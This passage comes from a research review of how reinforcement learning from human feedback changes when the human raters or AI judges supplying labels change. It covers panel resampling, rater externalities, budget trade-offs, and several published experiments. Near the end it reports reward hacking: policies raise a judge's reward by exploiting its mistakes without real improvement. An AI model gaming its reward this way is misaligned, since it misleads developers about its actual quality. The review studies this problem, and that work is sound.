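2. Draw many panels of three from this pool. Use the same aggregation rule and the same number of labels for each.
3. Train a reward model on each panel's labels several times, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the order of the training data.
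4. Separate the variance between panels from the variance between seeds.
5. Have every reward model score the same new answers, and count how many pairs change order from one panel to another.
6. Train policies with some of the reward models and compare what they do, such as how often they include a disclaimer.

The seeds matter because two training runs on identical labels can give different reward models. Suppose a developer draws 50 panels and trains five reward models for each, using different seeds. The score difference that a disclaimer makes has a variance of 0.25 among models from the same panel, and the panels' averages have a variance of 0.50. Averaging over five seeds leaves 0.25 / 5 = 0.05 of seed variance in each panel's average, so the panels themselves account for 0.45, a standard deviation of 0.67. With a β of 0.1, a shift of this size multiplies the policy's odds of using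 a disclaimer by about 800. If the panel variance were near zero, replacing the experts would change the score difference no more than retraining with a new seed.

The last two steps matter because conclusions can vary less from rater to rater than the underlying ratings do. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, the raters disagreed about individual days but mostly agreed about when a chatbot's behaviour had changed. Conclusions can also vary more than the ratings, because policy training amplifies small differences in scores.

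Training 250 reward models is expensive, though a developer can cut the cost by retraining only the final layer. The method also understates how much separately recruited panels would differ, because two panels of three drawn from the same 12 people share at least one member more than half the time. For a simple average, the variance between panels comes out about a quarter too small.

The InstructGPT team used a simpler, related procedure when it cross-validated across groups of labelers. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) developed the resampling step most fully, for tests of models, in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. One of their datasets has 350 chatbot conversations that all 123 raters judged for safety. They repeatedly drew a sample of conversations and a sample of raters, keeping each rater's judgments together. For comparison, they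 also drew judgments separately for each conversation, ignoring who made them. They then checked whether they could use the sampled data to distinguish a simulated model that matched the raters from a copy with 30% of its responses scrambled.

Ignoring the raters' identities made the evidence look stronger than it was. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when Pandita and colleagues ignored identities and 0.045 when they tracked them. With 20% of responses scrambled, 25,000 ratings were enough for a significant result when identities were ignored, but 50,000 were not enough when they were tracked. The researchers trained no reward models, so their results show the effect of treating one rater's many judgments as independent, but not how much a policy would change.

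A developer that has only its existing panel can run a cheaper check, leave-one-rater-out, by retraining without each member in turn. The full three-expert disclaimer panel has a learned difference of zero. Removing C changes the difference to −0.85, and removing either A or B changes it to +0.41. The jackknife, a standard method, gives a standard error of 0.84 from these three results, so the neutral result is very uncertain. But the check only shows the effect of removing a member. Replacing B with a second C raises the difference to +0.85, which is higher than any removal produces.

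### Who gains when a rater joins

Leave-one-rater-out measures how much the model changes. Wojtowicz and colleagues go a step further and calculate who is better or worse off as a result. They define the participation externality of person n on person m as

Γ(n, m) = U(m) when n is included − U(m) when n is left out

U(m), m's welfare, is an average over all the choices the model faces. The term for each choice is the strength of m's preference for one answer, multiplied by how far the model's probability of giving that answer exceeds one half. When n is left out, the others' weights are scaled up so that the total weight stays the same.

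Take the disclaimer panel again, and suppose that the model uses disclaimers at exactly the pooled rate. The experts' preferences for the disclaimer, in log-odds, are −0.85 for A and B and +2.20 for C. With everyone included, the rate is 50% and each expert's welfare is zero. Without C, it is 30%, which gives A and B a welfare of 0.17 each and C a welfare of −0.44. The externalities are the differences:

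| Expert included | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.22 |
| B | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.22 |
| C | −0.17 | −0.17 | +0.44 |

Including C makes A and B worse off, but that does not make C a bad rater, and including A or B also makes C worse off. The numbers also depend on treating consistent choices as strong preferences. C may choose the disclaimer 90% of the time because C cares about it a lot, or because C slightly prefers it and rates very carefully.

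Externalities are hard to measure from a few labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated them twice, each time from a random half of every person's comparisons, and correlated the two sets of estimates. The correlation was 0.90 for kidney allocation, with about 480 comparisons per person. It was 0.39 for answers from language models, with 57 per person, and 0.08 for trolley problems, with 69. The kidney questions also involved only five features, which made people's preferences easier to estimate. The researchers used simple linear models of preference and retrained no language models.

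The same paper shows that pooling can reward dishonesty. If Expert A, who prefers the disclaimer 30% of the time, instead rejects it every time, the pooled rate falls from 50% to (0 + 30 + 90) / 3 = 40%, which is closer to what A wants. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a rater whose honest choices vary in this way always gains by overstating a preference. Policy training can magnify the effect. With a β of 0.1, A's exaggeration would cut the share of the chatbot's answers that include a disclaimer from half to less than 2%.

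The incentive to exaggerate disappears if every rater always picks the answer they prefer. A rater can then change their label only by picking the answer they like less, which moves the result away from their preference. In that case, pooled training has the same average effect on welfare as choosing a rater at random for each question and following that person's choice. These results concern incentives and do not show that raters actually exaggerate. Still, an expert on a panel of three has far more to gain from exaggerating than one crowdworker among a thousand, and a developer that measures panel dependence from exaggerated labels will overestimate how strongly its experts disagree.

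### More items or more raters

A developer with a fixed budget can pay for labels on more items or for more raters. Which is better depends on where the variance lies. Return to the profession in which one clinician in five prefers the disclaimer 90% of the time and the rest prefer it 30% of the time. The true rate is 42%. With K randomly chosen clinicians who each give n labels, the variance of the estimated rate is

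V(between clinicians) / K + V(within clinicians) / (nK)

Here the variances are 0.058 between clinicians and 0.186 within them.

| Clinicians | Labels from each | Total labels | Standard error of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 14 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 14 points |
| 9 | 33 | 297 | 8 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 5 points |

Collecting ten times as many labels from the same three clinicians barely reduces the error, because it shrinks only the second term. Spreading the original 300 labels over 30 clinicians cuts the error by almost two-thirds.

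Published advice on whether to collect more items or more ratings per item has changed. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) favoured more items, because studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with half as many documents and two ratings for each. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* In simulations based on real datasets, they found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures, and that a fixed budget could give more reproducible results with fewer items and as many as 100 ratings for each.

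The choice of measure explains part of the conflict. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings. For every dataset, at least one measure could reliably distinguish two models with 1,000 ratings or fewer, almost always with more than ten raters per item. Measures that use the full spread of opinion gained most from extra raters. A measure that keeps only the most common label benefits less from them because it discards the minority's ratings.

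Pandita and colleagues' 2026 work on multi-level modelling shows that taking account of who gave each rating increases the number of raters or ratings needed. For one measure of the spread of opinion, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100. In a second dataset, where the same people had rated comments in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

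All of these studies are about testing models. Training a reward model differs because it needs examples of many kinds of prompt. Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 study that recommended one label on each of many items for training data. A developer can follow that advice and still consult many experts by giving each of them different items. This loses the crossed design, so the developer could also have every expert label a small shared set, perhaps 50 pairs, to measure how the experts differ.

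### What three raters cannot show about a profession

In the earlier example of a profession split 60 to 40, a randomly chosen panel of three sides with the minority 35% of the time, and a panel of nine does so 27% of the time. A panel needs nearly 70 members to bring this risk below 5%. Two separately recruited panels would reach opposite majorities 46% of the time with three members each, and 39% of the time with nine. Nobody could detect this disagreement from one panel's votes alone.

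Three raters also give a very poor estimate of how much raters vary across the profession. If raters' levels follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation across the profession runs from about half the panel's observed value to more than six times it. With 12 raters, the interval runs from 0.7 to 1.7 times the observed value, and with 30, from 0.8 to 1.3 times.

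Extra computation cannot substitute for more raters. Drawing new panels from the same three experts adds no new views, even if one expert can appear more than once, and the same is true of the jury system's repeated draws. Resampling the answers while keeping the same raters can produce a narrow confidence interval around an ICC, but that interval shows how the result would vary with other answers, not with other raters.

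Adding raters helps if the developer draws them at random from the people it wants to serve. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the developer then chooses the model that is best for those raters on average, the expected loss of welfare for the whole group shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of raters, so quadrupling the raters halves the bound. The proof does not cover experts whom a developer recruits through its own contacts, however many it hires.

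## How much results change when human raters change

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a panel-resampling test of reward models for a language model. Several experiments come close. Some retrain models on different people's judgments, while others only have different people choose between finished models. Most were designed to answer other questions, and few involve experts.

### OpenAI's five groups of labelers

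The closest experiment, and one of the oldest, comes from the InstructGPT work. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups of about eight people each. They trained five reward models, each on the labels of four groups, and tested how well each model predicted the choices of the remaining group. They used three random seeds, so the result does not depend on a single training run.

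The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in unseen groups 69.6% of the time (±0.9 points), compared with 72.4% (±0.4) for the groups they had trained on. Two labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted new labelers' choices almost as well as one labeler's choices predicted another's. The best possible score may be well above what the models achieved. At this rate of agreement, a model that always picked the more popular answer would match a given labeler between 73% of the time, if all the disagreement comes from pairs of answers that split labelers evenly, and 84%, if the disagreement is spread equally across all pairs.

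The gap of 2.8 points is reassuring for a developer that plans to replace some contractors with similar ones. All 40 contractors had passed the same screening test and received the same training. They worked from the same detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The instructions also required labelers producing training data to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when these conflicted. A new contractor who followed these instructions would reproduce part of the old contractors' judgments, whatever their own views.

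For the same reasons, the experiment provides little evidence about people from another population or profession, or about people working without those instructions. It also removed only a fifth of the panel at a time, so any two of the five reward models shared three of their four training groups. Each contractor supplied about 2.5% of the labels on average, whereas each expert on a panel of three supplies an average of a third.

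A large change in one kind of judgment can also have little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose the unseen labelers prefer answers without an AI disclaimer 70% of the time, but the reward model has learned the opposite preference from the other groups. On pairs that differ in this way, the model will be right 30% of the time, instead of the 70% it would reach if it had learned the unseen labelers' preference. If such pairs make up 7% of the test, overall accuracy falls by 2.8 points, which equals the entire gap that Ouyang and colleagues found. A policy trained with this reward model could then add disclaimers so often that every user would notice.

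In a second check, Ouyang and colleagues hired new labelers from the same vendors, without giving them the screening test, to judge the finished model. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones, so the preference was not limited to the people who had trained the model. But the original labelers preferred the biggest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and two panels can easily agree on a difference that large while disagreeing about closer calls. Ouyang and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and wanted further work on broader groups of users and on prompts that divide people.

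### Twenty crowdworkers at Anthropic

Roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied most of the data for Anthropic's early assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report that they decided whom to keep mainly by reading the workers' conversations with the model. They reasoned that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge answers well. They did not select workers for agreement with one another or with the researchers.

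Bai and colleagues later checked about 320 comparisons and found that the researchers and the crowdworkers chose the same answer only about 63% of the time, about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With a sample that small, the true figure could be anywhere from 58% to 68%. They suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

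If Anthropic's researchers had labelled the data themselves, more than a third of the labels might therefore have been different. Some of that difference comes from inconsistent judgments, which would also lead two researchers to disagree on some pairs, so the 63% agreement rate makes the two groups' standards look further apart than they were. Still, the largest reward model, trained only on the crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This may be because a model trained on many people's labels averages out some of their individual mistakes.

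Replacing one rater changes the results less in a crowd of this size than on a small panel, but it can still change them noticeably. If 20 workers supply 80% of the labels, each supplies about 4% on average. Suppose the crowd is evenly split on disclaimers, and one of these workers, who prefers them 30% of the time, is replaced by someone who prefers them 90% of the time. The pooled rate then rises by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 20 points on a panel of three. With a β of 0.1, a chatbot that initially used the disclaimer in half of its answers would then use it in 72% of them, compared with nearly all of them for the panel of three.

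Bai and colleagues also trained separate reward models on two halves of their data. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored the answers with the other. The two models' scores rose together until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher average scores than the other, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit that model's particular errors. The researchers split the data by comparison, not by worker, so the same prolific workers presumably labelled data in both halves. The experiment therefore cannot show what changing the raters does. But because two reward models can diverge under heavy optimisation even when the same people supplied the labels for both, a fair test has to subtract this effect before attributing a difference to the change of raters.

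### Changing the number of annotators

In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained reward models on labels from different numbers of people, but for simulated robots. The labels were crowdworkers' comparisons of short movement clips. The researchers took 10, 25, 50 or 100 annotators from the full pool and retrained every reward model in their comparison for each number, keeping the other settings the same. They wanted to see which kind of reward model copes best with conflicting labels, and they expected a larger pool to bring more conflict.

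The design shows that this kind of retraining is practical, since one graphics card was enough to train each reward model. But the design varies the number of raters, while the question for expert panels is how results change when the number stays at three and the people change. Answering that would take panel resampling. People also judge a robot's walk mostly by whether it stays upright and moves forward, which probably leaves less room for lasting differences of principle than judging a conversation about someone's mental health.

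### Models tuned on different social groups

The best evidence that changing the raters alters a language model's behaviour comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025). Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety training, so that raters would see some offensive ones.

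The researchers then tuned models on one group's ratings at a time, using the same number of ratings from both groups in each comparison. They did this for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' answers, and the researchers pooled the results across the seven models.

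Models tuned on women's ratings wrote less toxic answers than models tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored higher on emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on white participants' ratings scored higher than models tuned on Black participants'. The differences ranged from 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points. In the same study, the researchers measured how much behaviour changed when they altered a technical choice instead of the raters.

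| What changed | Quality scored | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | Toxicity | 3.5 |
| White or Black participants' ratings | Emotional awareness | 4.6 |
| Liberals' ratings or conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 4.9 |
| Five-point or two-point rating scale | Toxicity | 4.4 |
| Keeping every rating or taking a majority vote | Toxicity | 8.4 |
| DPO or another training algorithm, GRPO | Toxicity | 13.9 |

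The raters' social group mattered about as much as the rating scale, and less than the aggregation rule or the training algorithm. A developer that worries only about whom to recruit may overlook these larger influences. But changing the raters can change the direction in which the model moves, while a more effective algorithm mostly changes how far it moves in an agreed direction.

Keeping every rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points compared with an untuned model, while majority vote cut it by 15.8. Ali and colleagues describe this as a 53% greater reduction and conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The number of training examples cannot explain most of the gap. Keeping every rating does give the model more examples, about three per answer on average, but averaging the ratings leaves only one label per answer, as majority vote does, and it still cut toxicity by 22.9 points.

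A more likely explanation is that there was often no majority grade. With two or three raters and five possible grades, everyone may choose a different grade, and the researchers broke such ties at random. Picking one rater's grade at random for every answer cut toxicity by 14.6 points, almost the same as majority vote. Training only on answers with unanimous ratings cut it least, by 3.9 points, but raters were unanimous on only about 15% of answers. The experiment is good evidence against discarding ratings when there are few raters per answer, but weaker evidence about majority votes among larger panels, where ties are rarer.

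The effects of changing the social group are a limited guide to expert panels, because each group contained many people who disagreed among themselves. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Two groups whose averages differ by 5 points can include individuals who differ by much more. If individuals' ratings vary around their group's average, the average of three people will vary nearly seven times as much as the average of 138, the number of Black participants in the study. Ali and colleagues did not compare models tuned on different random samples from the same group, which would have shown how much this variation affects the model.

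Some of the effect may also come from some groups giving higher ratings than others. Conservative and Black participants rated answers higher for emotional awareness than liberal and white participants did, yet models tuned on conservative and Black participants' ratings scored lower for it. Perhaps lenient raters separate good answers from bad ones less clearly, so the model learns less from them. The way the researchers paired answers for training could add to this. Each person rated five answers drawn at random from more than 1,700, so most pairs of answers to the same prompt must combine two people's ratings. If a lenient person rated the worse answer and a strict person rated the better one, the training data could mark the worse answer as better.

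The third limit is the scorer, GPT-4o-mini. Two human experts checked a small sample of 50 answers and agreed with it about 85% of the time. Random errors in the rest would largely cancel over many answers, but a consistent bias would not. If Black participants have a different idea of what an emotionally aware answer sounds like than the one reflected in GPT-4o-mini's scores, a model that learned their idea well could lose points for it. The scores are therefore reasonable evidence that the models differ, but poor evidence that one group's ratings are better for training than another's.

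### One model for each expert

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the situation of a developer with a few experts. Nine experts, three of them language-technology researchers and six from the IT industry, had graded business proposals that AI systems generated from patents, on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. Lin and colleagues tuned a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on a small number of each expert's grades, then tested how well it predicted that expert's grades for other proposals. Each copy is therefore much like a reward model for a panel of one.

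The tuned copies gave exactly the same grade as their expert between 21.5% and 45.9% of the time, with an average of 33%. Before tuning, the model matched the experts 16% of the time on average. Agreement with expert A hardly changed, from 33.8% to 34.2%, while agreement with expert D rose from 9.4% to 45.9%. A developer that hired D would therefore have changed the model much more than one that hired A, at least by this measure.

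These percentages do not show how much the nine copies disagreed with one another, because Lin and colleagues tested each copy only against its own expert. To measure the effect of replacing one expert with another, they would have had to give all the copies the same proposals and compare the grades. The experts also had separate test sets, averaging only 49 proposals each, so some of the range comes from easier or harder proposals and some from chance.

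Counting only exact matches also treats a model that scores consistently higher or lower than the expert as a complete failure. This probably explains some of the very low starting figures, such as 2.3% for expert C, which is far worse than one would expect from guessing. Tuning can correct this error by teaching the model how strict the expert is, without teaching it which proposals the expert prefers. For a reward model trained on comparisons, only learning those preferences would matter.

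The experts' own inconsistency also limits how well any model could do. When some of them graded proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the grades stayed the same, and all the others moved by one point. The reported percentages are all multiples of one-eighth, so the number of repeated grades may have been very small. If the 37.5% figure is roughly right, even a perfect model of an expert would give the exact grade only between 38% and 61% of the time, and Expert D's 45.9% looks fairly good by comparison.

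The researchers in the same study also asked the experts to describe their criteria, and gave this information to the model by a second method, which makes small, targeted edits to its parameters. Compared with giving only the expert's professional background, adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one. The experts wrote their descriptions after grading, so they may have been rationalising. The editing method may also work poorly with long descriptions. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that an expert can write down a standard and then leave the panel without changing the reward.

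### Panels that pick a finished model

A simpler experiment lets many panels choose between existing models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. In each conversation, up to four models answered the person's opening message, and the person rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The participants included samples from the United States and Britain that roughly matched each country's population.

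From each of these two samples, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. They treated the model that a panel rated highest on average as that panel's choice, then calculated how well that model would serve the whole sample. They measured welfare both by the average rating people gave the model and by how often people preferred it to the other models they saw.

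Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that served the population worse. For any target level of welfare, a panel of 100 seemed to have at least as good a chance of reaching it as a panel of 10. Part of the reason is that each participant had rated about 14 of the 21 models, so on a panel of 10 each model's average came from about seven people. On a panel of three, it would come from two. Larger panels also had a built-in advantage because panel members came from the sample whose welfare the researchers measured, and a panel of 100 made up about a third of that sample.

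Kirk and colleagues also drew panels of 100 people from a single group. Panels of men chose models that served the American sample as a whole less well than the models chosen by mixed panels. Panels of only white Americans seemed to serve the whole sample better than representative panels did, but they left non-white participants worse off. Most of the sample is white, so the average can rise even when non-white participants are served less well. A developer that checked only the average would have concluded that it should exclude non-white people from its panel.

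No choice of panel could have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model in the American sample was people's first choice in only 45% of the opening turns where it appeared, usually alongside three other models. It would be the first choice less often if people compared it with all 20 other models at once.

The panels in this experiment selected a model rather than training one, so the results are limited evidence about reward models. A panel that picks from 21 finished models has to accept all the habits of the one it chooses. For instance, participants gave lower ratings to answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". A panel that disliked such phrases could avoid them only by choosing a model that seldom used them. A reward model could learn that dislike separately from the panel's other preferences, and policy training could then remove the phrases altogether.

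Participants also chose their own topics, so a panel could favour a different model because its members had different tastes or because they had asked about different things. Rankings changed with both. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. In a related analysis, rankings from random samples of 100 people varied so much that the top ten models were hard to separate. If ten models are almost equally popular, panels can disagree about which is best without doing much harm.

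### The size of the effect

These experiments suggest that replacing one large set of raters with another changes broad averages by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. Ouyang and colleagues found a gap of that size in how well reward models predict people's choices, and Ali and colleagues found a similar gap in how tuned models behave. The two figures measure different things, so their similarity is partly a coincidence, and neither comes from a small panel of experts.

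The effect of changing raters depends on how close they are to an even split. This is why it can be only a few points here, although one replacement in the earlier arithmetic made a chatbot switch from rarely using a disclaimer to nearly always using it. Suppose that one group prefers the less toxic of two answers 80% of the time and another group prefers it 70% of the time. With a β of 0.1 and an even start, both groups' policies will give the less toxic answer more than 99.9% of the time. If the groups instead prefer an answer 55% and 45% of the time, the gap between them is still 10 points, but one policy will give that answer 88% of the time and the other 12%. A test of average toxicity will mostly contain cases of the first kind, because most people agree that abuse is worse than politeness. The questions that divide experts are more likely to be of the second kind, and none of these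 studies measured them separately.

For a panel of three, agreement rates give a rough estimate of how many training labels would change if one rater were replaced. Suppose that all three raters judge every pair, that they agree as often as OpenAI's labelers, and that the developer takes a majority vote. Replacing one rater with another person from the same pool changes a label only if the two remaining raters are split and the newcomer disagrees with the person who left. The remaining two are split on about 27% of pairs. The newcomer would disagree with the departed rater on 27% to 50% of those, depending on how much the raters' disagreements are concentrated on the same pairs. The replacement would therefore change 8% to 14% of the labels. With the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, the range would be 14% to 19%.

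Some of those labels would also change if the same person judged the pairs again. We cannot tell from agreement rates whether the remaining differences are scattered quirks, which mostly cancel out in training, or a consistent preference that the reward model would learn. The existing experiments with human raters have not tested this on a panel of three experts.

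## How much results change when AI judges change

The effect of changing raters is easier to isolate with AI judges than with people. Researchers can have a second model relabel the same answers under the same instructions, then retrain with everything else fixed. Changing human raters usually changes something else too, because people tire, cost a lot and seldom all judge the same items. Results from AI judges show how a change of judge affects what a model learns, but they cannot show how much two clinicians would differ.

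### Two labellers for the same data

In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on software that edits images on request. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 each score the same edited images, and trained one reward model on each set of scores. They then trained the same image editor against each reward model and had both GPT models grade the results.

| Measure | GPT-4.1's labels | GPT-5's labels |
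|---|---|---|
| Labeller's accuracy against human experts' choices | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Reward model's accuracy against the same choices | 63.7% | 63.8% |
| Standard deviation of the reward model's scores | 2.87 | 2.53 |
| Trained editor's score, graded by GPT-4.1 | 6.375 | 6.292 |
| Trained editor's score, graded by GPT-5 | 5.834 | 5.768 |

GPT-5's labels were five points more accurate than GPT-4.1's, but the editor trained on GPT-4.1's labels scored higher with both graders. The gaps were small, at 0.083 and 0.066 points on a ten-point scale. In the paper's main experiment, training against a reward model of this kind raised the same editor's score by 0.40. Luo and colleagues give one score per editor and no margin of error, so the ranking could be due to chance. GPT-5's extra accuracy brought no visible benefit in this experiment.

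The reward models learned from GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were equally accurate, so GPT-5's advantage had already disappeared at that stage. Luo and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the wider spread of the scores learned from GPT-4.1, which they think gave the editor a clearer signal. A wider spread helps if it separates attempts that would otherwise tie. Stretching the scale would not be enough, because the usual form of their training algorithm rescales the scores within each group of attempts. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures how often a judge gives every answer in a group the same reward, since the policy learns nothing from such a group. Scores from an expert who grades almost every answer 4 out of 5 could be just as uninformative.

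Two reward models with equal accuracy can also rank many pairs differently. If each matches the experts on 64% of pairs, the two could agree with each other almost always or disagree on as many as 72% of pairs.

### One set of rubrics, five judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on medical questions, each time with a different judge scoring its answers. They used the rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues and tested the trained models on HealthBench's 3,931 English prompts. GPT-4o-mini was the main grader, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, regraded most of the answers.

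| Judge used in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 25.7% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9% | 29.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.2% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9% | 30.8% |

Training helped with every judge, but the best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst (8.2 points against 3.9). The gap between judges also depended on the grader. The policies trained with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges scored equally well when GPT-4o-mini graded them, but the DeepSeek-trained policy scored more than two points higher when GLM-5.3-Flash was the grader. A policy trained on one judge's scores may partly learn that judge's preferences, which another grader rewards less.

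The choice of judge also affected the length of the models' answers. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, the untrained model's answers averaged 1,610 characters. Training with Gemini as the judge raised the average to 3,016, and training with gpt-oss-120b raised it to 4,742. When the researchers cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 4,000 characters, the model trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 20.8%, below the untrained model's 26.6%.

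The ranking of judges changed in science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, models trained with DeepSeek as the judge had the lowest average score over five training runs (34.5%), while those trained with the best judge averaged 40.6%. But when Liu and colleagues tested one trained model per judge, averaging its results over ten orderings of the answer choices, all five models scored between 36% and 38%, and the untrained model scored 37%.

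### Dropping the answers that divide the judges

Liu and colleagues then combined judges in pairs. Averaging Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings gave a HealthBench score of 30.7%, between the scores obtained with each judge alone. To improve on this, the researchers dropped answers on which the judges strongly disagreed.

During training, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt. The algorithm makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. For each answer, the researchers calculated

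disagreement = (highest rating − lowest rating) / (points on the scale − 1)

If this gap exceeded 0.30, or 1.2 points on a five-point scale, they replaced the answer's reward with the average for the other answers in its group, so training pushed that answer neither up nor down.

The rule dropped about 5% of answers for Gemini and DeepSeek and raised the score from 30.7% to 34.7%. The best combination paired DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini and gave more weight to the more certain rating. It scored 33.0% without the rule and 36.4% with it, which was 2.5 points above the best single judge. GLM-5.3-Flash also ranked this combination first. On the science questions, the best pair beat the best single judge by only 0.6 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

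The medical gains are uncertain. On the 1,000-prompt sample, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 31.4% with no answers dropped, 33.0% with 5% dropped, and 27.3% with a looser threshold that dropped 2%. Dropping 2% of answers should make little difference, so the four-point fall suggests that training runs can differ by that much for unrelated reasons. The spread across the five single judges was about the same size, at 4.3 points. The confidence intervals for the medical scores account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between runs.

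Dropping contested answers also means that the policy learns only the preferences the judges share. Suppose one judge gives answers with an AI disclaimer a 5, another gives them a 2, and both give answers without one a 4. Averaging the ratings (3.5 against 4) would train the policy to leave disclaimers out. The rule instead drops every answer with a disclaimer, because the disagreement is 3/4 = 0.75, and the policy keeps using disclaimers about as often as it did before training.

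The rule is biased if one judge is stricter than the other. In four further runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, it dropped about a quarter of 25,600 answers. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of those, so the rule was mostly discarding DeepSeek's lower ratings. One question asked whether it could be right to override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say clearly that it was not, but the policy's answer defended overriding her. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. The rule dropped the answer, so the policy received no penalty for contradicting an explicit criterion.

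Liu and colleagues warn that the rule could discard a safety problem that only one judge correctly spots. On a panel of experts, the same rule would remove a lone dissenter's objections from the training signal whether or not the dissenter was right.

### A three-model panel as the reference

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge that supplied the reward, keeping the rubrics and settings the same. Reward hacking means that a model raises its reward without improving in the way its developer intended. The researchers also checked the model during training with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which did not supply the reward.

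Every 25 training steps, three reference models checked the rubric criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. In medicine, the share of this credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% when gpt-oss-120b was. The HealthBench score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then declined, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b kept its gains.

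This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' results, in which GPT-4o-mini was the better of the two training judges. But they trained for only 100 steps, which may have been too few for the policy to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, and GPT-4o-mini also graded the final answers. Their judges gave each answer one overall mark, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues' judges checked every criterion.

Each member of the reference panel agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of verdicts. The three models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 when compared with medical and science experts on macro-F1, a measure that gives passes and failures equal weight and reaches 100 for a perfect match. Mahmoud and colleagues note that human graders agree with each other to a similar extent. These scores are not directly comparable with the 95–97%, which comes from a different measure and different answers.

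The expert labels are a better test of what the extra judges add. When the researchers counted a criterion as failed only if all three models rejected it, the panel scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, no better than the best of the three models alone. Requiring unanimity may be a poor way to combine the votes, but the three models could also have made many of the same mistakes.

Removing the rubrics could reverse the panel's verdict. With the rubrics, the three models preferred the policy trained under gpt-oss-120b to the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without them, they preferred the original on 78.4%, because training had made the answers more complete but also longer and less accurate. A test that changes only the judge therefore doesn't measure the influence of the rubric's author.

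### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, had nine language models score the positions of 80 political parties in the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86. If we treat that as the reliability of a single model, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the nine-model average a reliability of 0.98. But this figure does not measure errors that the models share because their training data overlap, and Gara calls their agreement "nine correlated readings".

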